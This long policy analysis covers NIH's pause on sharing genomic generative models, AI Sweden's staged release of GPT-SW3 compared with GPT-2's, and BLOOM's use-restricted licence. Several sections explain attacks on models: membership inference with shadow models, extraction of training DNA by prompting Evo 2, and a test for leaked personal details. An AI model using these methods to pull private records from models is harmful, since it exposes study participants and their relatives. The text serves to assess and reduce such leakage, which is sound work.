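NIH keeps much of its volunteers' genetic and health information as controlled-access data. Scientists must apply to use the data for a stated project and accept an agreement called a Data Use Certification. The agreement forbids them to share the data, or anything derived from it, with anyone not named in their application.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), the notice that began the pause, classifies generative models and their parameters as "Data Derivatives". Approved users may keep training such models if NIH has agreed to that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must delete the models when the project ends. The National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic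 Data* explains that they can renew an expiring project to keep using them.

The rule applies to everyone approved to use the data, regardless of who funds the training. It did not affect Evo 2, because its developers used open databases. NIH reviews the proposed use of the data beforehand, but nobody examines the finished model, because NIH has already made the same release decision for all such models.

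NIH's reasoning starts from consent. Participants gave their DNA on the understanding that only approved scientists would see it, and some agreed only to research on a particular disease. A model that reproduced their records would disclose them to people outside that agreement. The permanence of open weights strengthens the case, although NIH does not discuss this in its notices. A volunteer who leaves a study cannot remove her record from weights that have already been released. Her DNA also reveals information about her children and siblings, so an attack invented in 20 years could still harm her family.

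### How a model can reveal a participant

A genomic model is supposed to learn patterns that many people share. Memorisation happens when it also stores details of a single record. In a dataset of 10,000 volunteers, for example, nearly all might have the letter A at a certain position, while one woman has a G there and, a little further along, a rare change that causes heart disease. Given a stretch of DNA containing the G, a model that has learned only general patterns will probably continue with the common, healthy sequence. A model that has memorised her record may continue with the disease-causing change. Someone who already had that fragment of her DNA could then learn that she carries the change.

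Memorisation is hard to distinguish from learning a real genetic pattern. If 40 volunteers from one region carried the same two genetic changes, a useful model ought to predict one from the other, so that prediction alone would not show that the model had memorised a volunteer's data.

An attacker can also try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, without extracting any DNA. This is called membership inference. If a study enrolled only people with schizophrenia, knowing that someone took part reveals the diagnosis. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the standard method. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on records of their own choosing and compares the models' confidence on records they were trained on with their confidence on other records. The attacker then looks for the same difference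 in the target model.

This method was designed for models that sort cases into classes, such as "high risk" and "low risk". NIH's pause covers only generative models, a term the notice does not define. A small classifier could leak more about the patients in its training data than a large generative model, so the pause's scope does not match the risk very well.

### What genomic and clinical models have leaked

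*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest recent demonstration that a genome model can reproduce its training data. The experiment used the published smaller version of Evo 2, prompting it with pieces of DNA from another collection and generating several continuations of each. If the continuations converged on the same sequence, the paper counted it as likely training data. This method recovered long training sequences without altering the model or looking inside it. Evo 2's training data were public, so the experiment exposed no private data. It also does not estimate how often a model trained on thousands of volunteers' genomes would reveal one of them.

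The attack needs only the model's outputs, so putting a model behind a website would not stop it, though the operator could limit the number of requests and watch for suspicious ones. Published weights give an attacker more information, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks, notes that membership inference becomes stronger when the attacker can observe a model's weights or internal activity.

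Researchers can also measure memorisation by planting invented sequences, known as canaries, in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) used this method with genomic data, repeating some canaries more often than others. After fine-tuning a model on the mixture, the researchers tested whether it predicted the canaries unusually well, whether they could make it write them out, and whether membership inference could detect them. Canaries allow a precise test because the researchers know exactly what they planted. But an invented sequence may stand out more than a real person's DNA, nearly all of which is the same as everyone else's.

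*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* explains that models trained on small groups of hospital patients often memorise heavily and are more vulnerable than models trained on millions of examples. Patients with rare diseases, who have the most to lose, are therefore also the hardest to protect, because there are few of them to train on. A model that performs much better on its training records than on new patients has probably memorised individual cases.

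### The request for comments and differential privacy

Two months after the notice, NIH issued its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), which was open for public comment from 30 May to 16 July. NIH asked how serious the leakage risk was, which "privacy enhancing technologies" could reduce memorisation or leakage, and what else might help researchers share such models safely.

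NIH did not name a preferred technique. Differential privacy is an obvious candidate because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one person's record can change the finished model. Let D be a dataset that includes a certain woman's record and D′ the same dataset without it. For any possible result of training:

P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′)

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. The developer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection. If an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that the woman did or did not take part, and ε is 0.1, nothing in the model can raise the attacker's confidence that she took part above 52.5%. The limit is 73% when ε is 1 and over 99.9% when ε is 8, so a developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving the value of ε has promised very little.

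To achieve this, the training algorithm calculates how each record would change the parameters, caps the size of each change, and adds random noise to the total. Practical versions allow a tiny probability that the limit fails. The noise makes the model less accurate, probably most of all on rare variants, because a pattern found in three people looks much like the individual details the method is meant to hide. Developers can reduce this loss of accuracy by training first on public genomes and using the protected ones only for fine-tuning. The standard guarantee covers one record at a time, so if a woman's brother and mother are in the same study, the developer would need to treat the family as a unit.

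Removing repeated records is a simpler precaution, and *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* cites evidence that it makes attempts to extract training data from language models less successful. Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, but the model can still memorise them.

NIH lists the responses to its request among the *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments* on its website. It does not appear to have issued the guidance they were meant to inform.

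### Whether the pause still holds

In March 2026, nearly a year after the notice, a branch chief at the National Cancer Institute presented the notice's terms as the current rule. The slides, *Data Sharing in Digital Age* (Boja, 2026), mark the topic of generative models trained on controlled-access genomes as "pre-decisional", which suggests that officials were still working on a policy. In August, NIH's online copy of the notice listed no replacement.

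Two later documents did not change the pause. In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a draft Controlled-Access Data Policy that would require researchers to protect 11 kinds of human data, including genomes, health records and images of the face. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed to open sharing and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low, or if a federal law or international agreement allowed it. The requirements apply to research "deriving data from human data" but do not mention AI models, and NIH did not say whether a model's weights count as derived data. The draft could still indirectly extend the pause to more models by putting more genomes under controlled access.

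NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) followed in April. It applies to people who build tools and databases with controlled-access data. These developers may not share derivatives of the data without NIH's approval and must destroy the derivatives when the work ends. The notice's examples of derivatives do not include models.

The part of the December draft most relevant to models concerns imputation servers. A cheap genetic test reads only some positions in a person's genome, and an imputation server estimates the rest by comparing the person's data with a panel of volunteers whose genomes were sequenced more fully. Users upload their data and get the results back without seeing the panel. NIH currently permits this only in limited cases, such as the server of its TOPMed programme, which encrypts the results and deletes the data after seven days. In the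 draft, NIH asks whether approved users should be able to run their own servers if they defend them against known attacks, meet NIH's security standards and have a federal agency fund or operate them. A hosted generative model would work in much the same way, so NIH already has most of what it would need for a rule on hosted models.

### What the pause costs

The pause does the most harm by making results harder to check. If a group reports that its model predicts which mutations cause a heart defect, only its collaborators with NIH approval can run the model, and people who set out to test a rival's claim are rarely its collaborators. After the project closes, the model no longer exists. The group may publish its code, and another scientist could apply for the same genomes and train a new model, but if the results differed, small differences in training would leave room to argue about which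 model was wrong.

Retraining also wastes money. If five laboratories need the same model, each must get access to the data and pay for its own computing. Unlike a rich laboratory, a small university that could have fine-tuned somebody else's model probably cannot do this.

The pause is also in tension with NIH's other expectations. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, NIH says it expects researchers it funds to allow open access to research tools they develop with its money, and recommends sharing software in a free and open format. The 2014 policy behind the data agreements was meant to ensure what NIH called "broad and responsible sharing" of genomic data. Researchers can obey all of these rules because the ban on passing on derivatives takes priority, but the public gets much less from the research.

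The conflict is likely to grow. In October 2026 NIH announced that it was working with the Department of Energy and the research organisation Biohub to prepare data for models that predict how cells respond to disease. The project will draw on existing biomedical data. If the data include controlled-access genomes, the pause would cover any generative models trained on them.

### One rule for every model, or a test of each

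A blanket ban is easy to administer and understand. It also avoids relying on leakage tests that may be too weak. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* reports that the standard shadow-model attack substantially underestimates leakage from models that have memorised any training data. A model could therefore pass a test in 2026 and fail against a better attack two years later, after its weights had been made public.

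Testers also have to choose the right measure. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) says attacks are usually measured by how many participants they identify while wrongly flagging very few other people. For instance, an attack on 1,000 participants and 1,000 other people might flag 50 participants and one outsider. Its average accuracy is barely better than chance because it misses 95% of the participants. But 50 of the 51 people it flags did take part, so average accuracy understates the risk to them. Testing is harder still with human genomes because relatives resemble each other. *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025) warns that traditional tests of individual records may not suit synthetic genomes.

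The ban treats very different models alike. A model fine-tuned on data from 200 patients with a rare disease falls under the same rule as one trained with strong differential privacy on data from half a million people. The ban also gives researchers no reason to take precautions, because a team that accepts lower accuracy to protect its volunteers must still delete its model.

NIH has restricted the sharing of genomic data before. In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who had a person's DNA needed only a study's summary statistics to work out whether that person was in it, and NIH removed such statistics from its public websites. After consulting the public in 2017, it reopened most of them in 2018 but kept controls for studies that institutions considered sensitive. The blanket restriction was a sensible first response to a new attack, but it lasted ten years.

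This time NIH could relax the rule sooner for the lowest-risk models. Requiring researchers to delete models when a project ends is the hardest part of the pause to justify, because people approved to use a dataset can already see its records, and a model trained on it reveals little more to them. Researchers could instead deposit the finished model alongside the data under the same access conditions, so that anyone approved for that dataset could check the published results. In its comments on the draft policy, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) similarly urged NIH to support "reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments".

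This would not help everyone. In NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, a collection of 142 submissions on the draft, Lucina Uddin of UCLA objects that scientists with fewer resources cannot readily meet the federal security standard for handling such data. Hosted models like the imputation servers would help them more, because the operator would handle most of the security requirements.

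Models should pass a stricter test before their weights are released openly. NIH could require differential privacy with a value of ε that it sets in advance, followed by an independent attempt to extract records and identify participants. NIH should rely more on the mathematical guarantee than on the results of the attack, because reviewers can check the guarantee from the training code and logs, and it also holds against attacks not yet invented. Models trained on small groups of patients would rarely pass, and NIH would be right to withhold their weights.

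Future participants could also decide for themselves whether models trained on their data may be published. The draft policy already accepts explicit consent as a ground for sharing data openly, and consent forms could include a separate question about models. That would avoid disputes like the one in England, described in a later section, where researchers trained a model on health records without wide consultation. People who enrolled before generative models were widely known never had that choice, so NIH should continue to bar publication of models trained on their data unless a model meets the stricter test.

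## GPT-SW3: a Swedish model released in two stages

In 2023 AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, released GPT-SW3, a family of language models for Swedish and related languages, in two stages. Approved applicants could download the models from January, and anyone could from 16 November. AI Sweden said that feedback from the first group supported the open release, but it published very little of that feedback. OpenAI had taken a similar approach with GPT-2 in 2019, but did more testing.

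### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write long passages of coherent English, and OpenAI feared malicious use, so at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the intervals gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

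OpenAI also let four research groups study the full model before its release. Cornell University examined whether readers believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, while the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's writing after fine-tuning. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan to publish the full model.

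Cornell's volunteers gave text from the three larger versions of GPT-2 credibility ratings of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from the smallest model to the largest. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the small size of the last increase made the company more inclined to publish. The Middlebury researchers, however, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

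Detection was also disappointing. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but its own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about 10.

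OpenAI published the full model anyway. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not know about every threat. Other developers had already released larger models, and OpenAI wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The tests had produced real evidence, but OpenAI had never said which results would make it stop. It also counted the small gain in credibility over the previous version in favour of release. A developer who compares each model only with the last one can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

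### What critics said about GPT-2

Academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's original decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. In contrast, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* questioned the common belief that access to AI is good in itself.

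Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI's results partly support this, because detectors trained on text from larger models worked better. OpenAI had published samples of such text in the spring, but other researchers could not generate their own from the full model. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called the staged release "a useful experiment".

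People still disagree about whether the caution was justified. In 2025 OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as outsized caution relative to the model's apparent power, and its former policy lead Miles Brundage accused the company of rewriting history, as Fortune (2025) reported. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, has reflected on how hard it is to predict when a risk will arrive, even for someone who is right that it will. Willison (2024) discusses Clark's essay in *GPT-2 five years later* and notes that by then anyone could train a similar model for about $20. The delay therefore could not have kept such models scarce for long, but a few months' warning may still have been useful in 2019.

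### How AI Sweden released GPT-SW3

AI Sweden developed GPT-SW3 with RISE (a group of Swedish research institutes) and a media and language project within WASP, a Swedish research programme. Vinnova, the national innovation agency, paid for much of the work, and the team trained the models on Linköping University's supercomputer. *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) describes models ranging from 126 million to 40 billion parameters. The training data was text in Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English, plus some computer code.

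In *GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, Gillblad (2023) described AI Sweden's concerns that people might use the models to write hateful, offensive or misleading text, and that the models might contain biases and sensitive information from their training data. He argued that the only way to understand these problems was to let people work with the models. AI Sweden had invited its partner organisations to test an earlier version in 2022.

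AI Sweden staged GPT-SW3's release by user group, unlike GPT-2's release, which was staged mainly by model size. AI Sweden's *Pre-release of GPT-SW3* (2023) invited applications from organisations and individuals working on language technology in the Nordic countries. Applicants had to belong to a Nordic company, university or public body and briefly describe what they wanted to do. Individual applicants also had to point to a recent piece of work, such as an article, code or a blog post. Staff checked each application by hand and could make exceptions.

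Successful applicants downloaded the weights and could have leaked them, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model the same year. Weights can also leak when a model is only hosted. Solaiman reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service.

Applicants also accepted a use-restricted licence adapted from the one for BLOOM, an earlier multilingual model. AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 license* listed 13 forbidden uses, including harassment, impersonation, medical advice and decisions about asylum. Users could share the model only with people who met the same conditions, and had to report those recipients to AI Sweden. They also had to give feedback on how the model performed, so this stage seems to have been a test as well as a precaution.

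### What the restricted stage found

Sahlgren (2023), in *Open release of GPT-SW3*, says AI Sweden collected feedback and therefore considered an open release "the natural next step". He does not say how many people had access, how many replied or what problems they reported. His slides, *Building GPT-SW3*, quote two participants, who both praise the project. One thought that models people could run on their own machines would be important for governments and for companies with valuable information.

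Ekgren and colleagues add that the first stage revealed no significant flaws or adversarial effects. They say it lasted about six months, although nearly ten months passed between the two announcements. Their conclusion is hard to interpret because AI Sweden had warned in the model card from the start that GPT-SW3 might produce hateful language, stereotypes and false statements. Users may have found nothing worse than these problems, or AI Sweden may have decided that the known flaws were acceptable.

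The lack of adversarial effects is also weak evidence of how strangers who had promised nothing would use the models. AI Sweden had chosen people with a professional interest in the models, and they had all promised not to cause harm.

Even a large group of representative users can miss a rare fault. Suppose 200 people try a model and each has the same independent chance, p, of meeting a serious problem. If nobody meets one, the highest value of p that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level comes from:

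(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 1.5%. If 10,000 people later used the model in the same way, about 150 could still run into the problem. Readers would have needed AI Sweden to publish the number of testers to make this rough calculation.

Two other projects tested GPT-SW3 more widely, but neither focused on misuse. From October 2022 to January 2023, visitors to a Stockholm art exhibition had more than 7,000 conversations with "Klara", a chatbot based on the model. Ekgren and colleagues present this as practical validation that the model can generate text. AI Sweden could also have used the conversations to count offensive or false replies.

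Vinnova provided 6.1 million kronor for the other project, in which companies and public bodies tried GPT-SW3 on tasks such as summarising and sorting documents. AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 validation project* says the project aimed to find out whether the model could make language technology easier to adopt. According to Vinnova's *GPT-SW3*, several partners found possible uses but also reported legal obstacles, technical constraints and weaker performance than other models. These findings could help people judge whether the benefits of release outweighed the risks, but the project did not finish until September 2024, ten months after the open release.

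### The reasons for opening the models

Besides the feedback, AI Sweden gave economic and political reasons. Its announcement said an open model would make Sweden more competitive and strengthen its welfare system. Organisations could adapt GPT-SW3 and run it on their own hardware, which they could not do with models available only as cloud services. Ekgren and colleagues worry that a few large companies will control language models, and consider this a more realistic danger than the apocalyptic risks others discuss.

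These are good reasons for an open release, but they were equally good in January, before anyone had completed the restricted stage. Evidence from that stage could in principle have changed the decision. If a tester had extracted private information, for example, AI Sweden could have kept the models restricted and told approved users to delete their copies. But it had not announced which results would lead it to do this, and it is hard to see what would have changed its mind except an obvious scandal.

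The new licence allowed commercial use and redistribution, but it was still not an ordinary open-source licence. The European Open Source AI Index classes it as a modified version of a use-restricted licence. If a user breaks the terms, the licensor can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model (AI Sweden, 2023). AI Sweden would have trouble enforcing this against someone who downloaded the weights without identifying themselves.

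### What a staged release needs

A staged release can inform a decision only if the developer knows what it is looking for and is prepared to act on what it finds. The developer should start with a stated threat, such as leaked personal data, and a way to measure it. The restricted stage also needs a set length. Solaiman notes there is no standard period, and that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The developer must also decide in advance which results would stop the release, and recruit users who can find the problem.

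| Requirement | GPT-2 | GPT-SW3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threat | Met: OpenAI studied propaganda, spam and phishing | Partly met: AI Sweden named hateful or misleading text, bias and sensitive information, but only in general terms |
| Measure | Mostly met: partners and staff measured credibility and detection, but studied bias less fully | Not met: AI Sweden published no measurements of these harms from the restricted stage |
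| Period | Partly met: OpenAI worked in steps of about three months but set no fixed dates | Not met: the announcements gave no end date |
| Rule for stopping | Partly met: OpenAI said findings could change its plan, but not which ones | Not met: AI Sweden announced no such rule |
| Users able to find problems | Met: four specialist groups studied the full model | Partly met: applicants knew language technology, but AI Sweden did not ask them to attack the model |

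OpenAI did considerably better than AI Sweden, although neither had a clear rule for stopping. Ekgren and colleagues say AI Sweden also lacked suitable benchmarks for generative models in the Nordic languages. They relied on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, but not whether it produces abuse or reveals somebody's address.

AI Sweden could still have tested for personal data directly. The training text included posts from the Swedish discussion forums Flashback and Familjeliv. The model card states that the released files contain no personally identifiable information, but Gillblad had warned that the models might contain sensitive information. The disagreement matters because a language model can memorise text, as a genomic model can memorise DNA.

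A small team could have taken 1,000 forum posts from the training data that mentioned a person's name and contact details, given the model the first half of each post, and checked how often it supplied the details. It could have repeated the test with similar posts that were not in the training data, to rule out lucky guesses. This test would not have needed a Swedish benchmark. AI Sweden might have allowed three months for it and agreed beforehand to withhold any version that revealed a real person's private details. It could then have retrained that version without the posts concerned.

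The team did catch one fault by working in stages, though this was during training. It trained the smaller models first and noticed that they often changed subject abruptly. A script had failed to mark where one document ended and the next began, and the team corrected this before training the larger models. The engineers knew how the models should behave and found the fault while it was still easy to fix. A good restricted stage should also make this possible.

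### The main objections

One objection is that vetting favours insiders. A Nordic employer and a record of published work helped applicants for access to GPT-SW3, but these have little to do with noticing that a model insults an ethnic minority. According to the model card, the training data does not necessarily reflect the whole Swedish population. People missing from the data are also less likely to work in language technology.

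*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to soften their criticism for fear that the developer would exclude them next time. The funder of a national model could appoint the board and reserve some early-access places for affected groups and people who are good at breaking models. It should pay these testers, since unpaid testing favours people whose employers already have an interest in the model.

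Another objection is that delaying release achieves little once similar models exist. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. GPT-SW3's 40-billion-parameter version was much smaller than BLOOM, which anyone could already download, and Ekgren and colleagues concede that large companies' models often handled Nordic languages better. GPT-SW3 therefore probably added little to what a propagandist could do in Swedish. It may have added something, because the same researchers argue that the Nordic research community lacked full access to the weights of any native-language model, and a propagandist could use that access too.

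This is a good argument for a short delay, and it justifies the open release better than the feedback did. But it applies only to misuse. A model that reveals a Swedish forum user's medical history harms that person no matter how many other models can write Swedish. A restricted stage gives the developer a chance to find the leak while few people have copies of the model.

Small teams also lack the staff to vet applicants and study their feedback. AI Sweden says on its *GPT-SW3* page that it does not have the resources to support users. The workload depends on how many people take part, however. Twenty paid testers with specific questions would probably produce more useful evidence than hundreds of volunteers whose comments nobody has time to analyse. Vinnova was already paying partners to test the model's usefulness and could have included some safety tests in the same grant.

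### Limited access before publication

Later guidance by Barrett and colleagues supports the general approach. They advise a limited release before a developer publishes weights, and list staged release as a way to reduce risk, alongside independent audits and attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour. They also tell developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to document the options they considered and why they chose one. With a threshold, AI Sweden's testers would have known what to look for, and a published record would have let outsiders judge the decision.

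*Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2, when it meant publishing the weights of a weaker model first. Companies that host their most capable models can now give a few outside testers or customers early access and admit more people later, although outsiders may never see the evidence behind that decision. A public institute could also host its model for the first few months, publish the test results, and release the weights only if the model passed.

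## BLOOM: shared construction and a licence that forbids some uses

AI Sweden adapted GPT-SW3's licence from the one for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers built on a French public supercomputer. The group, called BigScience, published the weights in July 2022 without staging the release or checking who downloaded them. It tried instead to reduce harm by sharing decisions widely during development and by attaching a licence that forbids 13 kinds of use.

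### The size of the project

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the public bodies that own and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) explain in *BigScience* that private companies were then training most large language models, with no oversight from other researchers or the people the models might hurt. The application for computing time emphasised openness, inclusion and responsibility.

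Published participant figures differ because they count different things. BigScience's ethical charter mentions over 900 researchers from 50 countries, while Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) gives over 1,000 from more than 70. Akiki and colleagues say that over 1,200 people registered, but they could trace direct contributions to the released work for only 365. GENCI (2022), the agency that owns the supercomputer, wrote of 1,200 researchers from 38 countries, but the 38 are the countries where 308 of the traced contributors lived.

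BLOOM's 46 languages include simplified and traditional Chinese as separate entries. The training data also covered 13 programming languages.

Hugging Face estimates that the computing grant was worth €3 million. Both CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* and GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022) say that training took the equivalent of 5 million hours. That is probably the size of the whole grant, which BigDATAwire (2022) also puts at five million hours. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, the main technical paper, give 1,082,990 hours for training the model. This fits the hardware, because the final run used 384 processors for 117 days:

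384 × 117 × 24 ≈ 1.08 million hours

Training BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, by the formula given earlier. The European Commission would now ordinarily regard a language model trained with that much compute as general-purpose.

### How the group made decisions

BigScience divided the work among 30 working groups on subjects such as training data, engineering, evaluation and law. The groups made decisions by consensus, which meant addressing the concerns of everyone directly affected or with relevant expertise before going ahead. Members worked mainly in writing so that people on different continents could take part.

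The ethical charter set out the group's shared values. Members drafted it through fortnightly meetings and written comments, specialists in ethics and law revised it, and the group adopted the final version through a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues admit that a questionnaire left less room for discussion, but it reached members who had no time for the meetings. Under the charter, any member who disagreed with a value had the right to object. The licence and the model card, rather than the charter, dealt with what outsiders might do with the model.

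Consensus was slow, and the supercomputer's availability set a deadline for the training data. When a decision was urgent or a deadline was close, Hugging Face often solved the problem with its own resources. Two of its employees also managed the programme. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help. The company therefore probably had more influence than the principle of consensus suggests, although the paper does not describe it overruling anyone.

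### Speakers choose the sources

Speakers of the languages in BLOOM's training data had the most direct power over that data. The organisers began with eight of the world's largest languages. On the advice of language communities, they expanded Swahili to include other Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to include other Indic languages. Any three people fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to select its sources and guide the processing. Le Scao and colleagues wanted this commitment to prevent the errors that arise when software sorts text by language and nobody on the team can read it.

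Volunteers identified 252 sources at hackathons, which communities such as Masakhane, a group working on African languages, helped to organise. Fluent speakers set the thresholds for filtering out spam in each language. Crude filters can exclude whole groups of people. Le Scao and colleagues cite an earlier dataset in which a block list meant for pornography also removed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English.

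The group took 38% of the data from OSCAR, a collection that software had gathered from the web, because the sources the speakers chose did not contain enough text for such a large model.

The rule of three also made a language's inclusion depend on how many volunteers it had. The charter's immediate goal was to cover the world's 20 most spoken languages, but BLOOM's list has no Russian, Japanese or German. It includes about 20 languages of sub-Saharan Africa, but together they supplied only about 0.4 of the 1,610 gigabytes of text (0.025%), while English supplied 30%. Inclusion did not guarantee that a language's speakers would get a useful model. In a translation test scored out of 100, BLOOM got 37.4 from Swahili into English but 1.3 from Swahili into Yoruba. A specialised translation model did no better on the second pair, so the shortage of text is not only BigScience's problem.

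### Whether this was co-design

Co-design gives affected people a share in decisions, but BigScience gave that share mostly to researchers. The largest group of contributors came from the United States. Akiki and colleagues name 29 of the contributors' 38 countries, and of those 29, only Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana are in Africa, although more than 40% of BLOOM's languages are African.

BigScience was not a legal entity and could not pay its contributors, which favoured people with a salary from elsewhere. Only 24 people answered a survey at the end of the project. Most had a background in computer science, and some criticised the dominance of English or found it hard to join late. Almost 70% said they would take part in a follow-up, but those who answered may have been the most enthusiastic. All these accounts come from the project's own members, and Akiki and colleagues' paper had seven authors,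 three of whom worked at Hugging Face.

A Yoruba-speaking researcher could help choose websites for BLOOM, but most people whose writing is in the training data had no say in whether it was used. The group asked some publishers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission. It also designed an international organisation through which data owners could set conditions, but could not fully establish it before training began.

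There was also little time to decide about release once the model was finished. Training ended on 6 July, and Hugging Face announced the release on 12 July. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) describe plans to test the model for bias during and after training. They acknowledge that such tests can reveal biases but cannot show that there are none. BigScience (2022) dated the licence 19 May, before training ended, so its drafters had to base it largely on the harms they expected.

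### What the licence forbids

The drafters first considered banning commercial use. According to Jernite and colleagues, they gave this up because commercial use was hard to define and often mattered less to the risk of harm than other features of a use. They listed forbidden uses instead, drawing on the model card, members' opinions and the EU's draft AI Act. AboutCode's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, a copy in a catalogue of software licences, contains all 13. In summary, nobody may use BLOOM:

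- to break any applicable law, or to exploit or harm minors;
- to spread falsehoods meant to harm others or personal details that could harm someone, or to defame, harass or impersonate people;
- to publish machine-generated text without saying that it is machine-generated;
- to discriminate against people or exploit a group's vulnerabilities;
- to make fully automated decisions that damage somebody's legal rights;
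- to give medical advice or interpret medical results;
- to generate information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes.

None of the licence's 13 use restrictions mentions weapons or military use. An army may therefore use BLOOM for any lawful purpose that the licence does not otherwise forbid, so the licence does little about dual use in the European sense.

The restrictions also apply to derivatives, which the licence defines to include fine-tuned copies and any new model trained on BLOOM's output to behave like BLOOM. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative, or offers either as a hosted service, must supply a copy of the licence and bind their users to the same restrictions. BLOOM's code has a separate open-source licence without these restrictions.

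It is less clear who could enforce the terms. The licence is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", who number over 1,000 and have no organisation to represent them in court. People or entities that distribute the model also count as licensors, so Hugging Face could probably enforce the terms. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but nobody can do this when the weights are on a private computer. Unlike AI Sweden's later licence, it has no clause that ends a user's permission after a forbidden use.

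### An altered copy in an asylum case

Suppose a programmer fine-tunes the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM to summarise interviews, then posts it online under a permissive licence that does not mention BLOOM's use restrictions. A contractor for an immigration office then uses this copy to flag contradictions in asylum seekers' statements.

The programmer has broken the licence by failing to pass on its terms, and the contractor is using a derivative for a forbidden purpose. But the contractor never saw the restrictions and could argue that it never agreed to them. The licensor could instead claim copyright infringement, which does not depend on an agreement, but it is uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights. Somebody would also have to discover the misuse. The contractor runs the model on its own computers, and a reader cannot tell from the summaries which model wrote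 them.

If a journalist found out, Hugging Face could remove the programmer's copy from its site. BigScience's members could complain to the immigration office, which might rather change its supplier than defend the breach in public. Neither step would help an applicant the office had already rejected. Because she is not a party to the licence, she would have to rely on asylum, discrimination or data-protection law.

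### How many developers use such licences

Before BigScience began, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) argued in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* for legally enforceable limits on how people use AI. After BLOOM, the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* offered almost the same terms as BLOOM's licence for use with other models.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 79,000 of the licensed models (12.1%) had use-restricted licences, and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The use-restricted count includes companies' own licences, such as the one for Meta's Llama models.

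McDuff and colleagues describe adoption of use restrictions as increasing. They cite their earlier paper, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), as finding that the share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the top 500 models had customised licences with use restrictions, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. The two counts may not be comparable, but they do not show continued growth in the share. Some developers have abandoned the restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied them to its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence.

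### Whether people obey them

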